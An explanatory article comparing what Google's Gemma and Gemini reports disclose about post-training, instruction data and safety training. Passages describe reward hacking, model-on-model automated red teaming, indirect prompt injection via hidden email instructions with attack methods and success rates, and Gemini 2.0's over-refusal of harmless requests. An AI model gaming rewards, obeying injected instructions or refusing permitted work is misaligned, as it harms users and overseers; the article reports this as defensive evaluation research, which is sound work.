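# What Google's Gemma reports reveal about its post-training, compared with the Gemini reports

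## The two model families and the documents that describe them

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, develops two families of large language models, Gemini and Gemma. Gemini is the commercial family. Google keeps its weights (the billions of learned numbers that make up a model, also called parameters) on its own servers and sells access through its apps and an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text or images to a model and receive a response. Gemma is the open-weight family, meaning that anyone can download the models and run them on their own hardware. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Gemma had passed one billion downloads.

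Gemma models are small. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) lists the largest Gemma 4 model at 31 billion parameters and about 64 gigabytes of memory before compression, so it fits on a single data-centre chip. Comparable figures are often unavailable for Gemini. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable model, without a parameter count, as Franzen (2026) noted in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*.

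Researchers outside Google who want to know how the company trains its assistants can download Gemma's weights, but they can use Gemini only through Google's products and API. Whether findings about Gemma also apply to Gemini depends on how much of their post-training the two families share.

### From raw model to assistant

A language model starts with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting pre-trained (PT) model continues whatever text it is given. If someone types "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?", a PT model may answer, or it may just as easily add more laundry questions, because the web contains many lists of questions.

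Post-training is all the training after pretraining that makes a model follow instructions, reason and behave safely. It produces the instruction-tuned (IT) model. The Gemma Team used the standard three-step sequence for the first Gemma models (*Gemma*, 2024).

The sequence begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. A person or a stronger model writes a good answer to the shirt question: blot the stain, rinse with cold water, work in detergent, wash. Training then raises the probability the model assigns to each token of that answer, given the question and the preceding tokens. In symbols, it minimises the sum of −log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the model, x the prompt and yₜ the t-th token of the example response. After many thousands of examples, the model also answers questions that weren't among them, such as one about coffee on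 a carpet.

Writing ideal answers is slow, and most people find it easier to judge an answer than to compose one. The reward model makes use of this. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the shirt question. Answer A recommends blotting and cold water, while answer B sends the shirt straight to the tumble dryer, where heat sets the stain. A human rater picks A. From a large number of such choices, developers train a separate model that gives any response a score, r. The Gemma Team used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

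P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is about 82%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to the shirt question, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the common form of RLHF, the policy is trained to maximise the expected score minus a penalty, β·KL(π ‖ π_SFT), which grows as the policy moves away from the fine-tuned model it started as. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. If raters had mildly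 favoured longer answers, a policy trained without the penalty might learn to write a 900-word essay on stains because it scores highest, a problem researchers call reward hacking. To limit reward hacking and tune the training settings, the Gemma Team had a larger model compare the policy's answers with those of a baseline.

Later Gemma generations keep this outline and replace many of the parts.

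### Which models got a report and which a card

Google documents its models in model cards and technical reports. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as a source of essential information on limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and compares technical reports to academic papers. A training method takes pages to explain, but a card typically gives it a line or two. In April 2025, Google promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release".

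The table pairs the releases by generation. Many of the card dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, which lists when each card was last updated, so the first version of a card may be older.

| Gemini release | Gemini document | Gemma release | Gemma document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) | Full report (2023) | Gemma 1 (February 2024) | Full report (2024) |
| Gemini 1.5 (February 2024) | Full report (2024) | Gemma 2 (June 2024) | Full report (August 2024) |
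| Gemini 2.0 (from December 2024) and 2.5 (from March 2025) | Model cards from April 2025; one full report for both (17 June 2025) | Gemma 3 (12 March 2025) | Full report (March 2025) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | Model card and a separate frontier safety report; no technical report | Gemma 4 (2 April 2026) | Model card at release; full report (July 2026) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.8 Flash (February to September 2026) | Model cards | Gemma 4 12B (3 June 2026) | Covered by the July 2026 report |
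| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon (from 30 September 2026) | Model card for Argon (13 October 2026); no technical report at Carbon's announcement | No new general model by early December 2026 | None |

Google kept its promise for the 2.5 family. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by the Gemini Team, also covers Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, which had been in use for months by then. Gemini 3 Pro has no equivalent report. Google says in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it included more than in earlier cards, and it refers readers to a separate report on dangerous capabilities. The scientific citations in the card's description of the architecture link to the Gemini 2.5 report.

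Gemini 4 has so far followed the same pattern. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the generation's first model on 30 September, and Google opened it to developers and consumers on 13 October, the date on its model card. Carbon followed on 28 October for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Franzen reported that day that there was no technical report yet. Carbon became generally available on 10 November, according to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026). *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the newest member, a cheaper model for coding and analysis, on 18 November.

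All four main generations of Gemma, the open family, have a full report, although Gemma 4's came about three months after the weights. The newest releases are specialised. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) described a model built on Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs, and *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced a healthcare model on 3 December.

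Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 are the most recent pair with full reports on both sides, so comparing documents is most reliable for them. Gemini 4 has no Gemma counterpart yet, so drawing conclusions from Gemma about the Gemini models now on sale also means inferring from one generation to the next.

### What Google says the families have in common

Google describes Gemma's relationship to Gemini only briefly. The Gemma Team introduced the first Gemma models as "built from the research and technology used to create Gemini models". In *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the team called Gemma 3 "codesigned with the family of Gemini frontier models". Farabet and Warkentin (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3*, linked it to Gemini 2.0 specifically. Google's launch post *Gemma 4* uses nearly the same wording but names Gemini 3.

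These phrases mean that Gemma and Gemini have a common origin. Architecture, software, training infrastructure and know-how would all count as research and technology. Read literally, the phrases don't mean that Google trained Gemma on Gemini's post-training data, that Gemma went through the same post-training steps, or that the two respond alike. "Codesigned" is perhaps the strongest, since it implies that Google made some decisions about the two families together. The Gemma Team did not say which, and a joint decision about the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) would be a much weaker link than a joint reward model.

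The specific claims of shared methods later in the reports are better evidence. For Gemma 1, the team used a subset of Gemini's tokenizer and changed the mix of pre-training data in stages, as the Gemini Team had advocated. In post-training, it trained the reward function "similarly to Gemini" and followed Gemini in adding fine-tuning examples of hedging and refusal to reduce invented facts. For Gemma 3, it used the full Gemini 2.0 tokenizer.

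The Gemma Team wrote that it trained Gemma 1 with "architectures, data, and training recipes inspired by the Gemini model family", so the two families could still differ substantially. According to the same documents, Gemma 1 handled only text, mostly English, whereas Gemini 1.0 also took in images and aimed at strong performance in many languages.

On its product page, *Gemma 4*, Google DeepMind promises that the models undergo the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary models. As worded, this promise covers protecting the systems and files involved and gives no information about how the models answer.

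### Why researchers want a stand-in

A researcher who has a model's weights can record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it produces an answer. They can also train the model further on different data and see what changes, or run exactly the same version years later. Gemma 4's licence, Apache 2.0, permits modification and commercial use.

Google also releases pretrained (PT) and instruction-tuned (IT) models together, which helps researchers study post-training. Both start from the same pre-training, so differences between them show what the later training did. The Gemma Team gave this as a reason for the first release, saying it expected the paired models to support research into the effects of instruction tuning. Google does not release the reward models or preference data used between the two stages.

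API users receive little beyond the model's responses. Google can update or withdraw a model, and its terms of use govern what customers may do. Users also cannot always tell whether a behaviour, such as a refusal, comes from the model or the product around it, because Google lists product-level safety filtering among its mitigations for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google's own staff can study Gemini closely. They have added probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to Gemini systems in public use, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The researchers also had a "helpful-only" Gemini, a variant trained to comply with requests instead of refusing them. Outsiders have neither kind of access, and Gemma is the closest model to Gemini whose internals they can examine.

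### Three ways to be a proxy

A proxy is a model that researchers study in place of another. Gemma could be a proxy for Gemini in method, if Google uses the same post-training techniques on both. It could be a proxy in data and safety policies, if Google trains both on the same examples and under the same content rules. It could also be a proxy in behaviour, if the two give similar answers, refuse similar requests and fail on similar tasks.

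Evidence that Gemma and Gemini share a post-training method is only weak evidence that they behave alike, because RLHF pushes a model towards whatever its raters chose. The Gemma Team trained Gemma 1's reward model on English-only preferences. If Google applied the same algorithm to Gemini with raters in forty languages, the two models could still answer a question in Korean very differently.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A small model can come to answer like a large one because it went through the same training, or because its developers trained it to copy the large one's outputs. It is hard to distinguish these cases with a behavioural test. Two models that match on one test may also differ on another. In the Gemma Team's own results, Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0 on MATH, a set of competition problems, close to the 91.8 of Gemini 2.0 Pro. On SimpleQA, which consists of short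 factual questions, Gemma scored 10.0 and Gemini scored 44.3. Small models have less room to store facts, and training both models with the same recipe would not remove that difference.

Shared data and policies are the hardest to establish from outside. Gemma 4's pre-training data ends in January 2025, and Google gives the same month as Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge cutoff. The matching dates are consistent with the two models drawing on a common collection of text, but also with Google gathering two separate collections at about the same time. They have no bearing on the examples used in post-training. A shared written policy is easier to confirm, but it establishes only what a model ought to refuse. How often the model actually refuses depends on its size, its training and the prompts people try.

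Each kind of claim needs different evidence. Sufficiently specific technical reports can support claims about method. Claims about data and safety policies require Google to disclose what it used for both families. Claims about behaviour require someone to give both models the same prompts and compare the answers.

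## How much the reports say about post-training, and about instruction data

Google's reports vary widely in how much they disclose about post-training. A revised version of *Gemini* (2023), the report on the closed Gemini 1.0 models, gives the fullest account of instruction data and covers post-training in about six pages. *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, on the open family, gives the most specific account of algorithms. It lists three published methods: BOND, which trains a model to answer as if it had picked the best of several attempts; WARM, which averages several reward models into one; and WARP, which merges models at three stages of reinforcement learning. *Gemma 2* (2024) gives some detail on both instruction data and algorithms.

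The table lists the documents in the order Google first published them. Lengths are approximate, and the Gemma lengths include the paragraphs on how to format a conversation.

| Document | Length of the post-training description | Instruction data | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini*, revised | Six pages | Sources of prompts, writers of responses, translation checks | SFT, reward model, RLHF |
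| *Gemma* | 400 words | English only; human and synthetic; chosen with a judge model | SFT, Bradley–Terry reward model, RLHF with an unnamed "novel" algorithm |
| *Gemma 2* | 350 words | English only; one named public source of prompts; responses mostly from a larger model | SFT, distillation, RLHF, model merging |
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | 300 words | Filters only | Distillation, BOND, WARM, WARP, verifiable rewards |
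| *Gemini 2.5* | 190 words, plus remarks on thinking and single abilities | Types of data only | SFT, reward modelling, reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 3 Pro model card | Two sentences, plus a list of safety measures | Types of data only | SFT, reinforcement learning |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | 170 words | The same filters as Gemma 3 | "Similar" to Gemma 3, plus a thinking mode |

The length of a passage is a poor guide to how much it reveals. *Gemma 2* covers model merging in a single sentence, but that sentence cites a paper that describes the procedure. The two general paragraphs on post-training in *Gemini 2.5* cite no papers. They report better data, more computing power for reinforcement learning, and algorithmic changes that kept long training runs stable, but they don't specify those algorithmic changes. Their longest sentence is about results, including a gain of 122 points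 over Gemini 1.5 Pro on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers.

Google has disclosed less about Gemini's post-training since 1.0. The Gemma team gave less detail about data and more about algorithms with Gemma 3, then little about either with Gemma 4.

### Two versions of the Gemini 1.0 report

Google first published the Gemini 1.0 report in December 2023, before Ultra, the largest model, was generally available. In a footnote, Google promised more details before Ultra's general release. The outline in the introduction covers architecture, training data, evaluation and responsible deployment, but has no separate chapter on post-training.

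The revised *Gemini* has a chapter on post-training, so anyone who cites the Gemini 1.0 report on that subject needs to specify the version. In December the team marked some benchmark scores "IT", for instruction-tuned. In the revision it marked the same scores "PT", defined in a note as post-trained. The Gemma Team uses "PT" for pre-trained models, so the label has opposite meanings in the two families' tables.

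The new chapter presents the usual sequence of SFT, reward model and RLHF as a loop. Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward outputs on which the reward model is less reliable. Further evaluation and rating then improve the reward model for the next round.

The chapter also shows that Google post-trained the same pre-trained models into two variants, one for Gemini Apps, its chat assistant, and one for the API, whose customers often want something other than a conversation. Google trained the Apps models to call services such as Google Flights and Google Maps, and fine-tuned API models to use programming and search as tools. A comparison of Gemma with Gemini, at least in that generation, therefore has to specify which variant of Gemini it means.

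### From Gemini 2.5 to the model cards

In *Gemini 2.5*, the description of post-training data shrank to two sentences. The Gemini Team called the data "carefully collected and vetted", like those for Gemini 1.5, and listed multimodal instructions with paired responses, human preferences and tool-use data. Elsewhere, the report says that the team used reinforcement learning to train the models to think before answering, curated a set of software engineering tasks, and enlarged the video data for post-training. The team attributed large gains in Indic languages and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean to work on data quality and evaluation, but did not describe the data used.

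The model cards are shorter still. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google wrote that the post-training data included instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and human preference data, and that reinforcement learning could draw on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data. The same card has a longer list of sources for the training data as a whole, including licensed data, user data, synthetic data and material from Google's workforce. Because the list does not separate pre-training from post-training, outsiders can't tell whether Google's employees wrote example answers or contributed something else. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the Pro card.

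The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to summarise their training content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives slightly more detail, and covers Gemini 3 Pro and the models based on it, up to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google wrote that it trains models on user data such as chats with Gemini Apps, with users' consent where the law requires it. It also used publicly available Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data, and may use fine-tuned internal models to do so. Private datasets from third parties cover educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics. Chats and model-written answers are obvious material for post-training, but Google did not specify at which stage of training it used them.

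Google also published a summary for Gemma 4, and the two documents differ only slightly. Both contain the same sentence about post-training data, which refers to "different types of instruction tuning data", along with reinforcement learning and preference data. That description would fit almost any current assistant, so the shared wording is not good evidence that the families share data.

### What the Gemma 4 report leaves out

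The Gemma 3 report covers techniques and rewards in two short paragraphs, which cite nine papers in total. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* replaces both paragraphs with a statement that the approach is "similar" to Gemma 3's, with the thinking mode as a significant difference. In this mode, the model writes out a reasoning trace before it answers.

"Similar" could mean that the team kept BOND, WARM and WARP, or that it replaced one or all of them. The team may still have used a large instruction-tuned model as the teacher, as it did for Gemma 3. The most serious omission is how the team trained the model to reason in its thinking mode, because some of the largest gains are on tasks that need reasoning. On AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2 and Gemma 3 27B scored 20.8. Nobody outside Google can say how much of that gain came from post-training. The Gemini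 Team had at least said that it used reinforcement learning to train Gemini to think.

The Gemma 4 report gives the number of chips used to pre-train each model (10,240 for the 31B) and the width and depth of the small drafting network that speeds up text generation. It gives less detail about training data, for both pre-training and post-training, and in this respect Gemma's documentation now looks much like Gemini's. The Gemma 3 report gave the size of the 27B model's pre-training data as 14 trillion tokens. The corresponding paragraph in the Gemma 4 report has no token count, only a list of data types and a cutoff date, in wording very close to that of the Gemini 2.5 report.

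### Where the prompts and answers came from

An instruction example consists of a prompt and a response. For Gemini 1.0, the team got prompts from outside vendors, licensed third-party sources and synthetic methods. Some prompts were single questions, and others included earlier turns of a conversation. The team used prompts from the same collections for SFT, human ratings and reinforcement learning. Human experts wrote some of the responses. Models generated others, and people revised or reviewed a portion of those. The team used data analysis tools to check that the examples covered a variety of topics, uses and abilities.

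A program can easily check some instructions, such as a word limit. *Gemini* reports that for these, the team generated synthetic examples and edited the responses until they complied. Following several instructions at once remained difficult. On an internal set of complex prompts, Gemini Advanced, the version of the assistant that ran on Ultra, followed 87.4% of the individual instructions but followed all of them in only 54.1% of the prompts.

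Most of the high-quality examples were in English, so the team collected some non-English pairs from people and produced others by machine translation. Some prompts don't work in translation, and the team filtered these out. A request for a poem in iambic pentameter depends on English verse, and a 1,000-word essay may no longer have 1,000 words in Finnish. A question about which word contains one E, two As and one U makes no sense in a language with another script. At least three human raters then judged each remaining translation, and the pair stayed in the data if a majority found it accurate.

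The team also tested whether training Gemini to discuss images made it worse at plain text. They trained one Apps version of Gemini Pro on text and image examples together and an equivalent version on text alone, then had people compare their answers to text-only prompts. The difference was 0.01 points, with a margin of error of the same size. On standard image benchmarks, SFT improved the API version of Ultra by 0 to 3.3 percentage points over the pre-trained model. The team thought this was most likely because the tuned model's answers matched the style of the reference answers. If so, the instruction data mostly taught the model to present answers it could already produce in the expected style.

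The Gemma Team fine-tuned the first two Gemma generations on English text only, so there was no translation step to describe. For Gemma 1, the team used both human-written and synthetic pairs of prompts and answers. For Gemma 2, it added internal and public data to the collection it had built for Gemma 1.1, an update of the first models. The public data included only the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of one million conversations between members of the public and 25 language models. None of the post-training sections names any other instruction dataset.

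This choice gave the team realistic questions without making it train on the answers of other companies' models. It may also have helped Gemma 2 on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), which was run by LMSYS, the organisation that collected the conversations. *Gemma 2* reports that the 27B model scored 1218 there, narrowly beating Meta's much larger Llama 3 70B, at 1206. Training on questions from LMSYS's users could raise a model's rating with those users by more than it improves the model for everyone else.

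A teacher, which the team described only as a larger model, generated most of the responses used to fine-tune Gemma 2. For Gemini 1.0, by contrast, human experts wrote some of the responses and checked others. SFT on a teacher's responses trains a small model to imitate a bigger one. If the teacher was a Gemini model, Gemma 2 could have picked up some of Gemini's behaviour even if the two shared no training examples.

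The team did not describe where the prompts or responses for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 came from. It listed multilingual ability among the goals of Gemma 3's reinforcement learning, so the instruction data were probably no longer English only, but the team did not confirm this in the report.

### Choosing the mixture with a model as judge

Developers also have to decide how much of each kind of data to use. Suppose that a tenth of the examples in one candidate mixture are coding tasks, and a third in another. The Gemma Team described in *Gemma* how it settled such questions for the first models:

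1. It set aside prompts that it did not use in training, in separate sets for abilities such as following instructions, factual accuracy, creativity and safety.
2. A test model and a baseline model each answered the same prompts.
3. The team shuffled the answers, which matters because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first.
4. A larger and more capable model stated which answer it preferred.

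The team had the judge reason step by step and gave it rubrics and "constitutions" (written lists of principles) to bring its judgments closer to human preferences. The team then chose the final mixture to increase helpfulness while limiting safety problems and invented facts.

This procedure lets the judge influence Gemma even if it writes none of the training data, because the team keeps the mixtures whose results the judge rates highly. The team did not name the judge, but if it was a Gemini model, this selection would move Gemma towards Gemini's preferences.

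For Gemini 1.0, human raters compared models' answers without knowing which model had written each one, and the Gemini Team also trained models to imitate such ratings. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model itself helps with quality control in SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The Gemma and Gemini families therefore both rely partly on models to check their training, but the description in *Gemini 2.5* is too general to show whether its procedure resembles Gemma 1's.

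### A sentence that credits Gemini

All four Gemma reports say, in nearly the same sentence, that including examples of attribution, hedging and refusal improves factual accuracy without making the model worse at other things. The Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 reports begin that sentence with "Following Gemini", a credit that the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports omit.

Attribution means keeping to a source the user supplied, so that a summary of a contract contains only information from the contract. Hedging means acknowledging that a question has no good answer. For example, if someone asks what year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize, the model should point out that she won two.

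The Gemini Team published measurements of both. In *Gemini*, it compared two versions of Gemini Pro for the API, one without any training aimed at factual accuracy and one after the final stage of post-training:

| Measure | Without factuality training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with factual errors, according to human checkers | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Attribution to the supplied source, according to human checkers | 40.2% | 60.0% |
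| Correct hedging, in an automatic test | 0% | 69.3% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the first two measures do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Hedging rose from zero, which suggests that the model hardly hedged at all until Google trained it to. But the comparison covers everything the team did for factual accuracy, so it can't separate the effect of SFT examples from that of reinforcement learning.

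The Gemma team gave no figures with its sentence crediting Gemini. The credit is still good evidence of a shared method but much weaker evidence of shared data, because "Following Gemini" could mean that the team reused Gemini's examples or that it borrowed the idea and wrote its own.

Later reports omit the credit, but the practice may not have changed. By the third generation, the team may have regarded it as its own. The paragraph around the sentence is identical in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* and *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, so it is unclear whether the team tested the effect again for Gemma 4.

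### Examples with the wrong name

The Gemma reports also list what the team removed from its post-training data: certain personal information, unsafe or toxic responses, duplicates, and "mistaken self-identification data". The last item presumably covers responses in which the assistant gives the wrong name or maker for itself, such as "I am ChatGPT, a model from OpenAI", which would teach Gemma to introduce itself that way. In a sample conversation in *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the model answers "Who are you?" with "My name is Gemma!"

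The filter for mistaken self-identification suggests that the team used text from models with other names. Such models would give the wrong name nearly every time the question came up, whereas human writers who knew they were working on Gemma would seldom do so. The Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 reports also introduce the list of what was filtered out with the words "When using synthetic data". It is harder to tell which models wrote the text, because the filter would have to remove ChatGPT answers in a public dataset as well as responses in which Gemini calls itself Gemini.

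The Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports no longer link the filter to synthetic data. Synthetic data may have become so common that the distinction was no longer useful, or the team may only have shortened the paragraph.

A teacher model may use a lot of bulleted lists, apologise often or avoid questions about elections, and a student model can learn these habits from examples that name no model. The habits can therefore remain after the wrong names are removed from the training data, and a Gemma model that never calls itself Gemini may still have taken on some of Gemini's manner.

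### What none of the documents provides

Google has not published the number of instruction examples for any Gemini or Gemma model. The EU form has only broad bands for the size of the training data, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text, and no separate entry for post-training.

The reports also omit the proportions of the mixtures, which directly affect behaviour. The description "data that encourage hedging" would fit a dataset in which 1% of the prompts rest on a false premise or one in which 20% do, but a model trained on the second might start to doubt ordinary questions. Researchers who wanted to rebuild Gemma's or Gemini's instruction data from the reports would have to guess the proportions.

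None of the reports includes a sample of the instruction data either. The closest thing in *Gemini* is three prompts that the team considered unsuitable for translation, printed without their responses. The Gemma Team used a knock-knock joke to illustrate its conversation format.

Finally, Google has not released the guidelines it gave to the people who wrote and rated responses. These would show, for example, whether raters should prefer a short answer to a thorough one, or how certain a model should sound about a disputed fact. The Gemini Team did disclose that Google DeepMind's contracts require vendors to pay data workers at least the local living wage.

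## Safety training and safety testing in the two sets of reports

Google described Gemini 1.0's safety training in enough detail to follow it from the choice of prompts to the reward model. For Gemma 3, it wrote only one sentence about using SFT and RLHF for safety. Yet Google says both families follow the same safety policies, its written rules on what models should not produce. If so, Gemma would be a proxy for Gemini in at least that respect.

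### How Google trained Gemini 1.0 on harmful requests

Safety training concentrates on the small share of requests that would draw a harmful response from an unprotected model. The Gemini Team called these "harm-inducing" queries, and in *Gemini* it described how it used them:

1. The team listed about 20 types of harm under its safety policies, including hate speech, ungrounded medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour.
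2. It gathered queries of each type from three sources. Experts and engineers wrote some, based on failures they had seen. Language models generated others from a safety policy and a few seed words, such as the hate speech policy and words for a demographic group. Automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, supplied more.
3. It paired the queries with safe and helpful responses for SFT. People supplied some of these, and a language model produced others by revising drafts and choosing between candidates.
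4. It collected preferences between responses to harm-inducing queries and added them to the training data for the general reward model used in RLHF.

The language model that revised the drafts followed "constitutions", which were variants of the wording of Google's safety policies. This approach was loosely based on Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022 in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to written principles. Each type of query had its own constitution. The one for elections required neutrality, so the model would replace a draft that named the better of two candidates with one that described both.

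The team noted that a flat refusal is harmless but doesn't help the person asking, and that harmful requests keep changing, so training on past examples may not cover new ones. They found it worthwhile to have models reason step by step about the safety policies instead of learning from one harmful example at a time.

In one test, a user asked for help with a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. An older version of Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, wrote the page and invited readers to join a community of "truth seekers". Gemini Pro called the request ethically questionable, recommended scientific sources, and advised adding clear disclaimers if the page was satire. The team presented Gemini Pro's answer as both safer and more helpful, though someone who needed the page as a prop for a play might disagree.

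Hate speech targets different groups in different countries, so translating the English examples would not have been enough for other languages. The team asked experts in each region to identify the relevant topics. Safety examples made only of text did not work on harmful queries that combined text and images, so the team built separate multimodal safety data. It later reported notable improvements in its image tests.

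That finding is relevant to Gemma, which has accepted images since its third generation. Neither the Gemma 3 nor the Gemma 4 report mentions image examples for safety training, though the Gemma Team may well have used them, since colleagues had already found that text alone failed.

### From fewer violations to fewer refusals

*The Gemini 1.5 Report*, an outside commentary on Google's report of that name, describes a similar combination of SFT and RLHF for the next generation. Google again used a method inspired by Constitutional AI, this time to correct unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. Google said the model should help the user unless no acceptable response exists, and should refuse in a neutral tone without guessing at the user's motives. The commentator found these goals reasonable but wrote that, in practice, Gemini usually refused without explaining why.

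*Gemini 2.5* suggests that balancing safety and helpfulness was difficult. The Gemini Team found that its 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused many harmless requests, so it concentrated on reducing those refusals in 2.5. Compared with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash had 12.7% fewer violations in English text but scored 13.2% lower on helpfulness and instruction following, while 2.5 Flash had 8.2% fewer violations and scored 13.6% higher.

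Violations in responses to images rose in all the newer models, by 1.8% for 2.5 Pro and 6.4% for 2.5 Flash. After checking flagged responses by hand, the team judged that the worse results in its automated tests overwhelmingly came from false alarms or violations that weren't serious. Most of the real violations involved explicit requests for sexual or hateful material, often in creative work such as historical fiction. The team published only changes from the older models, so readers can't work out how often any of these models broke the safety policies.

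To find failures faster, the team expanded automated red teaming into a game between models. Gemini models acting as attackers write messages meant to make the target break a safety policy or give an unhelpful answer. Other Gemini models score the replies, and the attackers use the scores to improve their next attempts. The attackers see only the target's text, as an ordinary user would. The system can produce thousands of useful examples an hour, which the team turns into tests and training data.

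In these games, the rate of dangerous content fell from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24.3% for 2.5 Pro, and the rate of unhelpful responses fell from 8.9% to 6.1%. The attacks were meant to cause failures, so these rates don't estimate how often failures occur in everyday use. The attackers, judges and targets all came from the same model family, so the games could miss a weakness they shared.

### Training against hidden instructions

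Google also trained Gemini 2.5 to resist indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads on a user's behalf. The Gemini Team tested the model as an assistant that could summarise and send emails. In the test, an attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions to forward private information. The model reads the email when the user asks for a summary, and the attack succeeds if the model sends the information to the attacker.

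The team generated the malicious instructions automatically in three ways:

- **Actor Critic** uses a model to write persuasive instructions, and refines them using the target's estimated probability of obeying.
- **Beam Search** adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise that probability.
- **Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP)** tries natural-language approaches such as role play, using only the target's written replies.

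The team then tried the best instructions from each method on 500 new conversations containing invented passport numbers. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the attacker obtained the number. The figures for Gemini 1.5 are derived from the changes the team published.

| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2 | 68.0 | 40.8 | 98.2 | 61.4 |
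| Beam Search | 84.4 | 67.2 | 4.2 | 99.4 | 63.8 |
| TAP | 82.2 | 98.4 | 53.6 | 87.8 | 30.8 |

The team credited the new training for the improvement in 2.5. It also concluded that Pro was less resilient than Flash because Pro was more capable. Pro did worse than Flash against two of the attacks, but considerably better against TAP. Even after the training, the best attack on each 2.5 model worked more than half the time.

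Gemma 4 can also call functions, so a developer could connect it to a mailbox and expose it to the same attack. The Gemma Team reported no tests of indirect prompt injection and no training against it.

### What the Gemma reports disclose about safety training

According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the Gemma Team filtered the pre-training data heavily for safety and used SFT and RLHF to steer the fine-tuned models away from undesirable behaviour. The team also included low harmfulness among the goals of reinforcement learning. The report does not list the types of harm or explain where the queries came from or who wrote the safe responses.

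The safety chapter of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* is even vaguer, mentioning "train-time mitigations" without naming any training method. In the model card, Google DeepMind added that it filtered its data for child sexual abuse material at several stages of preparation.

Pre-training filters are especially important for Gemma because Google also releases the PT models. A PT model has not been trained to refuse requests, so its only built-in safety measure is the removal of harmful material from its training data. Google filters Gemini's pre-training data too, and for the 2.5 family it applied filters for its strictest safety policies. It has not published enough detail to show whether Gemma's or Gemini's filters remove more.

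The safety training methods for Gemma and Gemini share only the broad outline of filtering, SFT and RLHF, which most developers of assistants use. The reports don't state whether Gemma's safety examples came from the same datasets as Gemini's.

### Comparing the lists of safety policies

The evidence that Gemma and Gemini share safety policies is much stronger. The Gemma 3 team wrote that it aligned its fine-tuned models with Google's safety policies "in line with Gemini models". The table compares four of the policy lists so that readers can check this statement. The Gemini 1.5 list comes from the outside commentary.

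| Area | Gemini 1.5 | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse and exploitation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hate speech | Yes | Yes, combined with harassment | Yes | Yes |
| Harassment | Yes | Yes, combined with hate speech | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexually explicit content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful disclosure of personal information | Yes | Yes | Only in the accompanying text | No |
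| Medical advice against scientific or medical consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of listed areas | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Gemma 3's six areas cover the same topics as Gemini 1.5's seven in almost identical wording, down to the example of Social Security numbers. Gemma 4's list is similarly close to Gemini 2.5's. Both give dehumanising members of protected groups as an example of hate speech and promoting suicide as an example of dangerous content. The Gemma Team evidently took its lists from the same written rules as the Gemini Team.

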